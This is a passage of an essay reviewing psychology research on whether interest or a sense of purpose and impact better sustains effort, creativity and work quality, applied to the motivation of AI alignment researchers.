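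If this also applies to research, an alignment researcher should think hard about impact when she chooses a project and then mostly forget about it while she works. She would still need regular reviews to check that the work serves its purpose. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, lost time on sparse autoencoders by improving scores without knowing whether the scores meant anything.

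Woolley et al. ran a larger experiment on the same idea as part of their 2025 work on resolutions. They asked Americans to download an app that scans the barcodes of food and cosmetics and rates the products' effects on health. They described it to one group as a fun game and to the other as a source of useful and important information. Among the 763 people analysed, the game group scanned an average of 11.55 products over 24 hours and the information group 9.18 (*d* = 0.21). The two groups were equally likely to scan at least one product, so the description affected how much people used the app but not whether they started.

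Woolley et al. registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, and when the effect was smaller than they had planned for, they registered a plan to recruit more people. But the two descriptions differed in more than tone, because the game version suggested quizzing friends about which of two products would score higher. That gives people a reason to scan more products even if they don't enjoy scanning. The experiment also had no group with a neutral description, so we can't tell whether emphasizing fun increased scanning or emphasizing importance reduced it.

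In their year-long study, Woolley et al. found that people who rated a resolution as more important did not enjoy it less at the next survey, four months later. Rated importance also did not weaken the link between enjoying a resolution and sticking to it. This seems to conflict with Fishbach and Choi's result, but believing that something matters is different from thinking about its importance while doing it. A researcher can be sure that her work is important without thinking about its importance while she fixes a bug.

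### Enjoyment now or benefit later

Woolley and Fishbach's 2016 experiments, described in their review, mostly changed what people looked for in an activity. In one, participants chose between two bags of baby carrots that were secretly identical. People who had to choose the tastier-looking bag ate almost 50% more than those who had to choose the healthier-looking one, and almost 50% more than a control group who chose the bag that looked more orange.

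Outside reasons made Amabile's writers write worse, and inside reasons didn't help. With the carrots, thinking about pleasure helped, and thinking about health didn't help nearly as much. The results may differ because the writers already loved writing and so had interest to lose, while few people feel strongly about carrots. Focusing on pleasure doesn't always work, though. People asked to focus on the taste of plain spinach ate no more than usual, and telling a new researcher to enjoy labelling data may not work either.

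Other researchers repeated the food result outside the laboratory, in a trial at five university dining halls where labels emphasised either taste or health (Medical Xpress, 2024). In one example from Fishbach and Woolley, calling turnips a "Healthy Choice" reduced consumption by almost 30% compared with calling them "Herb 'n' Honey Balsamic Glazed".

Woolley and Fishbach asked some people at a gym to choose the weightlifting exercise they enjoyed most and others to choose the one they thought most effective. Those who chose for enjoyment did about 50% more repetitions. The exercises were similarly difficult, but people may enjoy the exercises they are good at, and being good at them would by itself let them do more. Pupils also attempted more maths problems when their teacher provided music, snacks and coloured pens. But attempting more problems doesn't mean solving them well, and that distinction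 matters a great deal in research.

Their 2017 paper compared enjoyment and importance as predictors of persistence. It included five studies, according to Chicago Booth's *Want your New Year’s Resolution to stick?*. In a university library, students who found their material more interesting studied for longer, but students who thought it more important did not. Gym users showed the same pattern. In a study of 96 people with New Year's resolutions, enjoyment predicted who was still keeping them after two months. Woolley et al. repeated this result on a larger scale in 2025. They also tested it with 439 people who wanted to walk more, using step counts from their phones. People one standard deviation above average in enjoyment of walking took about 1,250 more steps a day. Rating walking as important made no significant difference.

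These are correlations, and people may enjoy walking more because they are fit enough to walk a lot. The library study also included only people who already thought studying was important enough to come. Importance may have affected who came, while interest affected when they left. The same may be true of alignment, where almost everyone on a research team already thinks the subject matters.

People also seem to be bad at predicting this about themselves. Woolley et al. gave 400 people three pairs of statements and asked which statement in each pair would better predict whether someone kept to a healthy diet. On average they picked the enjoyment statement 1.31 times out of three, slightly less than the 1.5 expected by chance.

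An unpublished experiment that Fishbach and Woolley describe shows how such a mistake can cost people money. Participants could earn $0.30 a minute rating photos of cute animals or $0.40 a minute counting the letters in words. About half of those who had a choice chose to count letters. But among people assigned to a task, those rating animals earned more because they kept going longer. To earn more at the lower rate, they must have worked more than a third longer on average.

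The same arithmetic applies to choosing a research project. Suppose an alignment researcher judges that one project would do twice as much good per month as another that she finds more interesting. The interesting project does more good in total only if she would stay with it more than twice as long, assuming her monthly output doesn't change. That is plausible if the important project would exhaust her in six months, but much less so if both are tolerable. The experiment suggests that she will underestimate how much longer she would last on the interesting project, but she can't use it to work out how much longer that would be.

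### From puzzles to research problems

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour. Woolley told an interviewer for PsyPost's *What really keeps people committed to long-term goals?* that most of her research had measured short-term persistence, such as a single study session. A researcher's interest has to survive months of failure, and an effect measured over five minutes could grow or disappear in that time. Goswami and Urminsky's results suggest that some disappear.

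The payoffs also differ from the impact motive because they were mostly money, prizes, health or career success, which benefit the participant. In the reward experiments, someone else chose the reward, often for a task the participant had never seen before. None of these experiments tested people with a previous commitment to the payoff, such as an alignment researcher who has identified motivation because she endorses the case for her work. The people with resolutions come closer, since they chose their own goals, but mostly for their own benefit.

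For a researcher, the free period is something like the time after she stops believing in the plan behind her project. Her ordinary week has no obvious equivalent, because her reason to work doesn't disappear at the end of the day. The 1971 and 1973 experiments suggest that someone who began out of fascination and spent three years justifying every project by its impact might be less fascinated than when she started, once she no longer believes the justification. Nobody has tested this on researchers, and the short-lived effects in adults are a reason to doubt it. But this risk is different from boredom, and she might not notice it while she still believes in the plan.

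Amabile's experiment is the closest to research in that her participants had chosen their field and experts judged what they made. The other experiments counted minutes, repetitions, carrots or barcodes. They are evidence about persistence, and even on that they mainly show that people do more of what they enjoy. None of them measured whether anyone understood a problem more deeply or reached a correct answer.

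## Experiments that give people a reason to help others

In the reward experiments, the person doing the work almost always received the reward. Other researchers have given people a reason to help somebody else, which is much closer to the impact motive, and then measured how long or how well they worked.

### Ten minutes with a scholarship student

The best-known of these experiments took place in a university call centre, where paid callers phoned former students to ask for donations. The work was repetitive, and many people said no. Part of the money paid for scholarships, but the callers never met the students who received them.

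In *Impact and the art of motivation maintenance*, Grant, Campbell and colleagues (2007) divided 39 callers into three groups. Seventeen spent five minutes reading a letter from a scholarship student about the difference the money had made to his life, then five minutes asking him questions, such as what he planned to do after graduating. Twelve read the same letter and discussed it among themselves. Ten worked as usual. The call centre recorded each caller's phone time and donations for one week before the sessions and another week one month later.

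| Group | Minutes on the phone, before | Minutes, a month later | Donations, before | Donations, a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met the student | 108 | 261 | $186 | $503 |
| Only read his letter | 143 | 147 | $252 | $254 |
| Neither | 120 | 179 | $232 | $261 |

A month later, the callers who had met the student were about one standard deviation ahead of the others in both phone time (*d* = 1.01) and donations (*d* = 1.08). These effects are very large for such a short meeting, and the sample was tiny. The assignment wasn't fully random either, because the callers who met the student were those at work when he could visit. The two groups had performed similarly beforehand, though.

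The result for phone time is weaker than it looks. Callers who had neither the letter nor the meeting also spent more time on the phone, and their increase narrowly missed statistical significance. When Grant and colleagues compared them directly with the callers who had met the student, the difference in donations was significant but the difference in phone time was not.

In *Employees without a Cause*, Grant (2008) reported a second test with 45 callers at a public university. Managers had invited a graduate student in anthropology to explain what her fellowship had allowed her to do. The 23 callers on shift that day listened to her and asked questions for 15 minutes, and the other 22 did not meet her. A month later, the callers who had met her were ahead by about 1.0 standard deviations in pledges and 1.1 in donations, based on Grant's test statistics. The effect was about the same size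 as in the first test, but this was not an independent replication, because the job and the lead researcher were the same and work schedules again determined who met the student.

Both experiments measured effort much better than quality. In the first, callers raised about $1.73 a minute on the phone before they met the student and $1.93 afterwards. Their time on the phone more than doubled, so most of the extra money came from calling for longer. They may also have become slightly more persuasive, but the experiment was too small to show it.

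### Why reading about the benefit wasn't enough

The callers who only read the letter learned the same facts about the student's life from the same manager, but they hardly changed. Grant and colleagues ran two laboratory experiments to find out what contact adds.

In one experiment, 30 undergraduates could spend up to 45 minutes improving two job application letters by a student named Eric. Some had first chatted with Eric, who was working for the researchers, for about four minutes about topics like sport and the weather. Those who had met him spent an average of 31 minutes on his letters, compared with 24 minutes for the others. They also felt more strongly that they were helping him, and this feeling statistically accounted for most of the extra time.

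The other experiment separated contact from the importance of the task. Grant and colleagues told some students that Eric needed a job to pay his rent and stay in college, and told others that he wanted extra spending money. Some students also saw Eric at the door before they started, but he neither spoke to them nor smiled. The 119 students in the analysis worked for these average times:

| | Saw Eric | Didn't see Eric |
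|---|---|---|
| He needed the job to stay in college | 30.5 minutes | 25.8 minutes |
| He wanted spending money | 26.7 minutes | 27.0 minutes |

Students who knew that Eric's education was at stake, but who hadn't seen him, worked no longer than those who thought he wanted spending money. Students worked longer only when the stakes were high and they had also briefly seen Eric (*d* = 0.49). The evidence for this interaction is modest (*p* = 0.04), but it suggests that high stakes alone may not keep people working.

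Nobody checked whether Eric's letters got better. Someone who spends an extra five minutes on a letter may improve it or may make only trivial changes.

Grant and Hofmann (2011) proposed that messages about a job's purpose work better when they come from the people who benefit from it than from leaders. They gave the example of SonoSite, an ultrasound equipment maker that invited Army captains to tell employees how its equipment had saved soldiers' lives.

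### A purpose for boring schoolwork

Experimenters can give work a purpose by having people meet a beneficiary, or by getting them to connect the work with a contribution they would like to make. Yeager, Henderson and colleagues (2014) tested the second approach on schoolwork in *Boring but Important*. They studied what they called a self-transcendent purpose for learning, meaning a wish to learn for the sake of something beyond oneself, such as helping other people.

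The researchers first surveyed 1,364 low-income students in their last year at ten urban high schools in the United States, according to KQED's *How a Bigger Purpose Can Motivate Students to Learn*. For a few minutes at a computer, the students could either do simple, boring work or switch to something more tempting. Those with a stronger purpose for learning kept at the boring work for longer. They were also less likely to have dropped out of college many months later, according to a research summary reprinted by the Society for Humanistic Psychology (2015). But students with a strong sense of purpose may also have had more confidence or more help at home, so the survey can't show that purpose kept them in college.

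Yeager and his team therefore ran experiments. In one, a single short exercise encouraged students to link their schoolwork to a contribution they wanted to make to the world, and their science and maths grades improved over the following months. In two shorter experiments, thinking about such a purpose led people to study tedious test-review material more deeply and to keep their self-control during an increasingly boring task. More self-interested motives, such as wanting an enjoyable career, did not consistently have the same benefits on their own.

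These experiments don't show that impact is a better motive than interest, because they don't compare people who are interested in their work with people who have a purpose. Wanting an interesting career is different from being interested in the work at hand. A student who dreams of becoming a marine biologist can still find today's algebra dull. Yeager's team also deliberately chose dull tasks, so the students had little interest in the work to draw on. The experiments show what helps when interest is missing, which is common in research.

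These results seem to conflict with Woolley and Fishbach's library study, in which students who rated their material as more important didn't study for longer. The difference may arise because a general rating of importance covers everything from passing an exam to curing a disease, while Yeager's team asked about a purpose that involved other people. Interest may also have had more influence in the library because students could choose what to read and when to leave.

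### Community goals and learning

Grades depend on both effort and understanding, so they don't show clearly whether a purpose changes how people think. Vansteenkiste and colleagues came closer to measuring this in *Motivating learning, performance, and persistence* (2004), three field experiments in which high-school and college students learned from a text or did physical exercises. Some students heard that the activity would serve an intrinsic goal (contributing to the community, personal growth or health), while others heard that it would help them make money or improve their image. The researchers also varied whether the wording supported the students' sense of choice or pressured them.

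Vansteenkiste and colleagues measured students' test results, their persistence, and how deeply they processed the material, meaning how far they worked out its meaning instead of memorising it. Students given the intrinsic goals did better than those given goals of money or image, and the intrinsic goals worked best when students felt no pressure. Self-determination theory predicts this, since even a good goal feels imposed when someone else imposes it. A supervisor who tells a new alignment researcher that lives depend on her results might be giving her a good goal in a very controlling way.

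This is the best evidence here that a reason for working can affect the quality of thought. But the researchers compared intrinsic goals with money and image, so the difference may arise partly because thinking about money makes people learn worse. Among the three intrinsic goals, only contributing to the community is an impact motive, because a goal like becoming healthier is about benefiting oneself.

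In *Less is sometimes more*, Vansteenkiste, Simons and colleagues (2004) gave some students both an intrinsic and an extrinsic goal for the same learning activity. These students did better and persisted longer than students with only the extrinsic goal, but worse than students with only the intrinsic one. If reasons added up, as payoffs do in temporal motivation theory, having both goals should have worked best. The goals affected performance and persistence by changing how much students wanted to master the material, so adding the extrinsic goal seems to have drawn their attention away from understanding it. In research, it might be better to tell someone only that a project could protect people than to add that it would also look good on her CV.

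Learning from a text is still different from doing research. Someone has already worked out what the text explains, so a test on it can have an answer key, whereas a researcher has to find out things that nobody can yet mark as right or wrong.

### Labelling tumour cells

Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, measured both the amount and the accuracy of people's work in one experiment. They hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small tasks, to mark cells in medical images. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment. They earned ten cents for the first image and a cent less for each one after that, down to a minimum of two cents, and could stop whenever they liked.

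Everyone did the same task but heard different explanations of it. One group heard that they were marking tumour cells to help medical researchers, who had more images than they could label. This group also received thanks. A second group marked "objects of interest" and heard nothing about the purpose. A third group also marked "objects of interest" but learned beforehand that nobody would keep their work. The table compares the first and third groups with the second, in percentage points.

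| Outcome | Told it helped cancer research | Told it would be discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled at least one image | +4.6 | −4.0 (not significant) |
| Labelled five or more images | +8.5 | −2.8 (not significant) |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | +0.7 (not significant) | −7.2 |

Knowing that their work served a good purpose made people do more of it, but did not clearly make them more accurate. About 46% of people told that they were helping cancer research labelled five or more images, compared with 37% of those told no purpose. Among Americans, knowing the purpose improved accuracy by 3.9 points, which was on the border of statistical significance. Among Indian workers, the estimated effect on accuracy was slightly negative.

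Workers who were told their labels would be discarded showed the opposite pattern. They did about as much work, but less carefully. Chandler and Kapelner suggest that these workers had no reason to be careful because they knew nobody would check their labels. This is plausible because they didn't rate the task as significantly less meaningful than workers who were told no purpose. So the drop in accuracy may have come from a lack of checking instead of a lack of purpose. Either explanation should concern a researcher who suspects that nobody will read her results, since careless work could make her conclusions wrong.

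Doing more work may also lower its quality. People who had already labelled more than ten images were about 14 points less accurate on the later ones. Chandler and Kapelner think those who did the most were probably working too fast. If so, a purpose that persuades people to keep going could produce more labels but less accurate ones.

Afterwards, the workers rated the task on five-point scales. Americans who were told its purpose rated the task 1.3 points more meaningful than those who were not, but only 0.3 points more enjoyable. Only people who finished the task answered, so the figures are rough. But they suggest that even in a five-minute task, a purpose can motivate people without making the work much more interesting.

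Chandler and Kapelner's workers did more even though they saw reminders of the tumour cells in eight places on the screen, whereas in Fishbach and Choi's experiments, thinking about the goal of an activity made people stop sooner. The activities Fishbach and Choi studied, such as yoga and origami, can be pleasant in themselves and usually benefited the person doing them. Marking cells is dull, so the workers had little enjoyment to lose by thinking about its purpose. If that explains the difference, it could help a researcher to think about the purpose of her work while cleaning data, but she would do better to forget it while playing with a surprising result.

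### Scientists and alignment researchers

The people in these experiments were callers, students and online workers, none of whom were doing research. The nearest case among scientists is Grant's anecdote about a programme at Northwestern University that introduces Alzheimer's scientists to patients. One scientist who had worked on the disease for about four years said they had known nobody with it and had no idea what living with it was like. Scientists in the programme said that meeting patients reminded them how their work could make a difference, but nobody measured whether they did more or better research afterwards.

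In *Relational Job Design and the Motivation to Make a Prosocial Difference*, Grant set out a theory of which jobs make people feel that they help others. He describes a job's impact by how much it affects people, how many people it affects, how often, and whether it prevents harm or brings gains. He treats contact with the people who benefit separately, so a job can have a large impact without any contact.

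Alignment research could affect everyone, and the harm it aims to prevent could be enormous, but it affects people infrequently. Grant contrasts chefs, whose meals affect customers many times a day, with research chemists, whose findings affect people much less often. Alignment researchers who work on future catastrophes are in a worse position than the chemists, because they may never find out whether their work helped anyone. Grant (2008) describes a similar problem among nuclear plant workers and pool lifeguards, who guard against rare disasters and seldom experience their work as making a difference, although lifeguards may eventually rescue someone.

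Alignment researchers also have no contact with the people they hope to protect from a future disaster. In this they resemble the students in the experiment with Eric's letters who knew the stakes were high but never saw him. Those students worked no longer than students who thought little was at stake. Half an hour of editing is a poor model of a career, and the students learned about Eric's situation from a form, whereas alignment researchers chose their cause. But if the result carries over, reminding researchers how much is at stake will do little for their persistence.

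The dullness of a task may matter just as much. Alignment projects include plenty of dull work, such as labelling answers, repeating runs and checking other people's code, and a purpose is most likely to help with this. These experiments don't show whether a wish to help others makes people more or less inventive, because none of them had judges rate the originality of the work, as Amabile did with poems. The fundraising experiments also didn't measure how much the callers enjoyed their work, although Grant's surveys of employees look at interest and prosocial motivation together.

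A team with no beneficiary to meet could try to find one by working on a more immediate problem. Researchers studying why a language model makes up facts could spend an afternoon with a journalist who has published one of those made-up facts, or with engineers at another lab who would use their method. Within weeks, they would get thanks, complaints and evidence about whether a fix works. Nobody has tested whether this keeps researchers going, and a team that regularly meets people with today's problems may come to work mainly on those, even if its members joined to prevent something much worse.

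## Studies of employees, cadets and volunteers over months and years

The experiments with callers, students and online workers gave people a new reason to work and recorded what they did, usually within an hour or a month. To study the reasons people already have, researchers ask them why they do their jobs and compare the answers with how well they perform, sometimes months later. These comparisons are weaker evidence of cause than experiments.

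### Interest, pay and the quality of work

Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, were the first to combine the evidence on whether interested people perform better. They used 183 samples from schools, workplaces and sport, with 212,468 people in all. After they corrected for imprecise measurement, the correlation between intrinsic motivation and performance was 0.26. It was higher for the quality of performance (0.35) than for the quantity (0.26).

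If performance follows a bell curve, a correlation of 0.35 means that someone whose interest is one standard deviation above average will typically do better work than about 64% of people. That is a noticeable advantage, but most of the differences in performance come from other factors, such as talent, training and luck.

Cerasoli and colleagues had expected interest to matter more for quality than for quantity. Good work on a complex task takes skill and personal investment, which people give freely when they are absorbed in it. Assembling as many boxes as possible mostly takes steady, structured effort, which outside pressure can also produce.

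They also compared interest with financial incentives. Each figure below is the difference in performance, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in interest or incentives, with the other held constant.

| Kind of performance | Interest | Financial incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Quantity | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Both together | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Incentives barely predicted quality once interest was accounted for. But Cerasoli and colleagues took the incentive figures from a 1998 meta-analysis by Jenkins and colleagues and combined them with their own correlations for interest, so the two sets of figures come from different people doing different tasks. The incentive figure for quantity may also be too high. A later meta-analysis by Irsova corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer positive results, and found that financial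 incentives had only a weak effect even in laboratory experiments.

Interest was also more strongly correlated with performance when rewards depended on performance only indirectly (0.45) than when they depended on it directly (0.30). Cerasoli and colleagues reason that a direct reward gives people a second motive to do well, so their performance depends less on interest. A researcher on a fixed salary is closer to the indirect case, but the 0.45 correlation comes from only eight samples, which varied widely.

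The total sample size is also misleading, because about 93% of the people were in education, and two sources supplied nearly 80% of them. The estimate for workplaces, 0.34, rests on 42 samples and 13,583 people. The correlation was higher when people rated their own performance (0.37) than when someone or something else measured it (0.26), so interested people may slightly overrate their work. Doing well at something also makes it more enjoyable, which Cerasoli and colleagues accept could explain part of the link.

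Cerasoli and colleagues' main limitation for comparing interest with impact is that they didn't measure the impact motive. They divided motivation into interest and incentives, which they call a substantial oversimplification, since autonomous motivation includes more than interest. A researcher who works to prevent a disaster isn't working for an incentive in their sense, because she gets no reward for performing well. Their results suggest that interest predicts quality better than pay does, but comparing interest with the wish to help requires studies that measure both.

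### Pulled by the work, pushed by the result

*Does Intrinsic Motivation Fuel the Prosocial Fire?* (Grant, 2008) studied 58 firefighters and a group of fundraising callers. People with a stronger wish to help others persisted longer and produced more when they also found the work interesting. Grant suspected that the wish to help might not be enough without interest.

He reasons that interest keeps a person's attention on the work in front of her, while the wish to help directs it to a later result. Someone who enjoys the work feels drawn to do it, but someone who values only the result has to push herself, which is tiring. A firefighter who cares about the public but dislikes the job may work her shift conscientiously and leave when it ends.

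Interest alone was also weakly related to performance among the 140 callers, for whom Cerasoli and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.16.

Statisticians call this pattern an interaction because the effect of one motive depends on how strong the other is. Grant and Berry (2011) give a later example in *The Necessity of Others Is the Mother of Invention*. They asked 90 security officers at an American military base why they did their work, with answers such as "Because it's fun" and "Because I want to help others through my work". Nine months later, supervisors rated how creative the officers had been since, for example in finding faster ways to repair equipment or planning for unfamiliar threats.

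The table shows how each officer's predicted rating differs from that of an officer who is average in both motives. The predictions come from Grant and Berry's regression, and the differences are in points on a seven-point scale. "High" and "strong" mean one standard deviation above average, and "low" and "weak" mean one below.

| | Low interest | High interest |
|---|---|---|
| Strong wish to help | −0.2 | +0.9 |
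| Weak wish to help | −0.4 | −0.3 |

Among officers with a strong wish to help, the interested ones scored 1.1 points higher than the uninterested ones. Among those with a weak wish to help, the gap was only 0.1. Interested officers scored about 1.2 points higher if their wish to help was strong rather than weak, while for uninterested officers the difference was about 0.2. Officers with just one of the two motives were rated slightly below average.

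Grant and Berry note that supervisors may like subordinates who are both keen and helpful and give them generous ratings. Only a third of the officers they invited took part. The two motives also often went together (a correlation of 0.55), which makes it harder to separate their effects.

### Interest finds ideas and the wish to help selects them

Grant and Berry wanted to explain why research on interest and creativity gives mixed results. In earlier studies they reviewed, interest predicted creativity more consistently in art and writing than in work where ideas must also be useful, such as business or product development. They suggest that people notice and remember what fits their desires, so a curious person notices what is new, much of which turns out to be trivial. They cite 1960s research on architects who loved their work but struggled to design creative buildings because they cared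 more about novelty than usefulness.

On this account, the wish to help gives people a standard for choosing among their ideas, which curiosity alone does not. It does so by prompting perspective-taking, which means trying to see a situation as someone else sees it. Grant and Berry cite a finding that when academics took the perspective of practitioners, the practitioners judged the resulting research more useful.

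Researchers surveyed 111 employees of a water treatment plant and had a supervisor rate each one's creativity. Among employees with a strong wish to help, a difference of one standard deviation in intrinsic interest went with a rating 0.45 points higher. Among those with a weak wish to help, interest was unrelated to the rating. The same difference in interest went with a rating 0.60 points higher among employees who often tried to see things as others did, but was unrelated to the rating among those who seldom did.

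These were still correlations, so Grant and Berry ran an experiment in which 100 students suggested ways for a local band to earn more money. All the students chose a study that past participants had supposedly found fun. Half were told they would do that study, and the others that it was full and they would have to do a boring one, but everyone did the same task. Separately, half of the students read that the band's members could hardly support their families, and half that the members had successful careers and played as a hobby. Two people with experience of the music business, who didn't know which student had read what, rated the ideas for creativity from 1 to 7.

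| | Band needed help | Band was comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Students got the "fun" task | 4.96 | 3.81 |
| Students got the "boring" task | 4.11 | 4.04 |

The theories disagree about what happens when someone who already enjoys an activity gets another reason to do it. Among students with the fun task, ideas scored about one standard deviation higher when the band needed their help. This is evidence against the view that a helpful purpose makes people less creative by turning enjoyable work into a mere means. Unlike the reasons that made Amabile's writers less creative, the students' reason was about somebody else, and it gave them some information about what a good idea would have to do.

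The band's need made no difference for students with the boring task, who may have been annoyed as well as uninterested because they hadn't got what they asked for. Spending a few minutes on suggestions for a band is also very different from spending a year on a research problem.

Three things weaken the evidence further. First, the raters scored novelty and usefulness together, so it is unclear whether the wish to help made ideas more useful, more original or both. Second, perspective-taking, the proposed link, explained only part of the effect. When Grant and Berry added it to the analysis, the interaction between the two motives shrank by about a third at the water plant and a fifth in the experiment. Third, all three interactions only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance in the main analyses, although the result for the officers was stronger when Grant and Berry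 allowed for supervisors who had rated several people. As with Amabile's writers, the true effects could be smaller than reported.

For alignment, it also matters whom the employees wanted to help. Grant and Berry asked them, and about nine in ten at both workplaces mentioned both coworkers and civilians or members of the community. That is closer to wanting to be useful to the people around you than to wanting to prevent a catastrophe. Grant and Berry expect perspective-taking to work badly when the people who benefit are anonymous, because it is hard to imagine the viewpoint of someone you know nothing about. An alignment researcher can more easily imagine what an engineer at another lab needs from her method than what people who may be alive in thirty years need. Grant and Berry also leave open whether their findings apply to the natural sciences, where an idea can be good without being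 useful to anybody in particular.

Wanting to help people also differs from wanting to meet their expectations. Grant and Berry contrast their results with a 2006 study by Goncalo and Staw, in which groups with collectivist values were less creative. They suggest that people who value harmony hold back odd ideas, whereas people who want to benefit others look for new ways to do it. If so, a researcher in a small field with a widely shared plan could care a great deal about the field's goal and still become less original because she doesn't want to disappoint her colleagues.

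### Coupons for the family

Grant later co-authored a study with a different result. In *When Job Performance is All Relative*, Menges, Tussing and colleagues studied a company in Mexico that processes discount coupons from American shops. The workers, all women, take each coupon out of its container, scan it and check that the system has counted it correctly. The company pays them by the hour, whatever their speed.

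Menges and colleagues asked 97 of these women how much their families motivated them to work and how interesting they found the job. For two weeks, the women also rated their energy and stress each morning, and the company's computers recorded how many coupons each woman processed relative to her daily target.

Women who were more motivated to support their families processed more coupons, but only if they found the job dull. Among these women, each additional point on the seven-point scale of family motivation was associated with a performance score 4.5 percentage points higher, or about 36 more coupons a day for someone with a target of 800. The wish to help other people made up for low interest in this study, whereas among the firefighters and callers its effect depended on their being interested in the work.

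Menges and colleagues explain this with the idea that people can think of an action in terms of how they do it or why. Someone unlocking a door can think "I turned the key" or "I let my spouse into our new home." When a task is tedious, people can think about why they are doing it instead. They have little enjoyment to lose by doing so, like the online workers who labelled tumour cells.

The women's energy ratings partly fit this explanation. Among those who found the job dull, women with stronger family motivation tended to have more energy in the morning, and women with more energy tended to perform better. But energy accounted for only about a ninth of the difference in performance, so most of the effect must have come about in some other way.

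Menges and colleagues expected family motivation to protect bored workers from stress, but it didn't. Among women who enjoyed the job, those more motivated by supporting their families reported more stress. The researchers suggest that a family's dependence puts pressure on women who otherwise enjoy the work, particularly since most workers in such factories live below the poverty line.

They also ask whether a motive can be identified and introjected at once. A woman can sincerely believe in supporting her family and also feel guilty whenever she falls short. The same question applies to a researcher who agrees with the case for alignment work but feels ashamed whenever she takes a weekend off. In the coupon factory, the women who enjoyed their work were the ones whose stress rose with the importance of the cause, so enjoying research may not protect her from stress either.

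### Why the results differ

The kind of output is one possible explanation. A person can scan more coupons through determination alone, but coming up with a better safety procedure also takes ideas. This would fit the studies by Yeager's team, in which thinking about a purpose helped students with tedious schoolwork. But it doesn't explain the results for Grant's callers, whose work was also repetitive. For them, the effect of wanting to help still depended on interest.

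Menges and colleagues emphasise the people who benefit. The women in the factory love their families, see them every day, can tell what their wages pay for, and may feel that nobody else will help them. A caller raising money for students she has never met has none of these advantages. This fits the experiment with Eric's letters, in which high stakes helped only if students had seen him. An alignment researcher who is afraid for her own children's future falls in between, because she knows and loves the people she is trying to protect but, unlike a coupon worker, can't see her work benefiting them at the end of the week.

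How the work helps people may also matter. A coupon worker supports her family by having the job, whether or not she finds coupons interesting. Alignment research protects people only if it is good, and good research requires ideas. In Grant and Berry's studies, people with a strong wish to help but little interest in the work had no more good ideas than anyone else.

The studies may also disagree for simpler reasons. Almost all the women Menges and colleagues studied had strong family motivation, and those one standard deviation above average were already at the top of the scale, so the comparison was mostly between strong motives and very strong ones. All of these studies had fewer than 150 people, too few to estimate an interaction precisely, so some of the disagreement may be due to chance. The studies were also short for a question about careers. The coupon study measured performance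 for two weeks, and the longest gap between motive and result in Grant and Berry's work was nine months, for the officers.

A strong purpose can probably keep a researcher going through dull work if the people she is helping feel real to her, but there is much less reason to think it can replace curiosity when the work depends on new ideas.

### Money, career and the wish to do good

At the water plant, Grant and Berry also measured reasons for working besides interest and the wish to help, including external motivation ("Because I need to pay my bills"). In the full analysis, which included perspective-taking, the link between interest and creativity was weaker among employees who worked more for the money, whereas it was stronger among those who wanted more to help. The finding about money is less secure, because it wasn't significant until perspective-taking was in the analysis, and nearly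 everyone said that they needed the money.

The results for identified motivation are harder to interpret. The answers on its scale included "Because I think it's important" and "Because I don't want to cause harm", which an alignment researcher might say. Identified motivation didn't strengthen the link between interest and creativity, and if anything weakened it slightly. Believing that a job is important may not particularly help a person choose between ideas, whereas someone who wants to help certain people knows whose problem to solve. But the scale also included wanting to do a good job and finding the work satisfying, so it is a poor measure of belief in a cause.

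Wrzesniewski and colleagues (2014) reported a related result for cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Cadets who had instrumental motives as well as internal ones tended to have worse outcomes than those with internal motives alone. If "instrumental" covers every reason beyond the activity itself, this finding counts against the impact motive, because a researcher who wants to prevent a disaster has a reason beyond the research.

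But Wrzesniewski and colleagues define internal motives differently. Menges and colleagues quote their description of motives where "the desired outcome is intimately, intrinsically connected to the activity itself", and apply it to women who see scanning coupons as a way of caring for their families. If that connection is close enough, wanting to protect people by doing alignment research could also count as internal. The definition is loose enough to include almost any sincere purpose, so it doesn't settle the question.

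A more useful question may be how closely a researcher connects the result with the work. One researcher wants AI systems to be honest with people and spends her days finding out why a model makes things up. Another ranked the world's problems, put AI at the top, and would readily move to lobbying if the ranking changed. Both are motivated by impact, but the second would exchange research for any other route to the same end. Her motive is closer to what "instrumental" usually means, and the West Point result gives her more reason for concern. It gives clearer reason for concern to a third researcher, who loves the problems but has also started to think about how good a job at a famous AI company would look.

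## Surveys and grant records of working scientists

Among scientists in industry, those who care more about salary or intellectual challenge apply for more patents, while those who care more about contributing to society apply for neither more nor fewer. The salary finding contrasts with the West Point result, which might suggest that wanting money or a career gets in the way of good research.

These findings rest on counts of working scientists' patents, papers and citations, the most direct kind of evidence on the question. The weakness of this evidence is that the scientists' motives were not experimentally assigned.

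### Motives and patents in industry

Sauermann and Cohen cite a 1976 book by Pelz and Andrews among the works that suggest ways other than money to motivate research staff. But they knew of very few large studies that linked individual scientists' motives to what firms invent, so they did one using a US government survey of 1,707 people with doctorates.

One study averaged each person's ratings of intellectual challenge and independence into one score, because both are close to intrinsic motivation and had very similar effects. Among people in the same field, industry and type of research, with similar experience and training, those who scored one standard deviation higher had applied for 19% more patents. The average was 3.66 applications in five years, so 19% is about 0.7 of an application.

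A one-standard-deviation stronger desire for salary was associated with 15.9% more applications. A stronger desire for responsibility was associated with about 11% fewer, perhaps because these people prefer broader duties in the firm to bench work. The estimate for contribution to society was almost exactly zero. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% fewer applications to 10% more, but an association as strong as the one for challenge is unlikely.

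Many patents are trivial, but the link with challenge and independence was stronger for patents that a firm had licensed or turned into a product, at about 28%. The wish to contribute to society again made no significant difference.

Talent is a more serious worry, because able people may both enjoy challenge and invent more. The survey had no test of ability, so Sauermann and Cohen used the standing of each person's doctoral programme. This looked like a poor measure at first because it didn't predict patents at all. When they removed the 2.3% of people with more than 20 patent applications, graduates of better programmes did have more patents. The figure for challenge and independence also fell from 19% to about 12%, so a few very prolific inventors account for part of the link, but it also holds among the rest.

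The result for money depends partly on where people work. When Sauermann and Cohen compared only colleagues in the same firm, the figure for salary fell from roughly 20% to 10%, while the figure for challenge and independence fell only from about 28% to 23%. People who want money may choose firms that pay for each patent.

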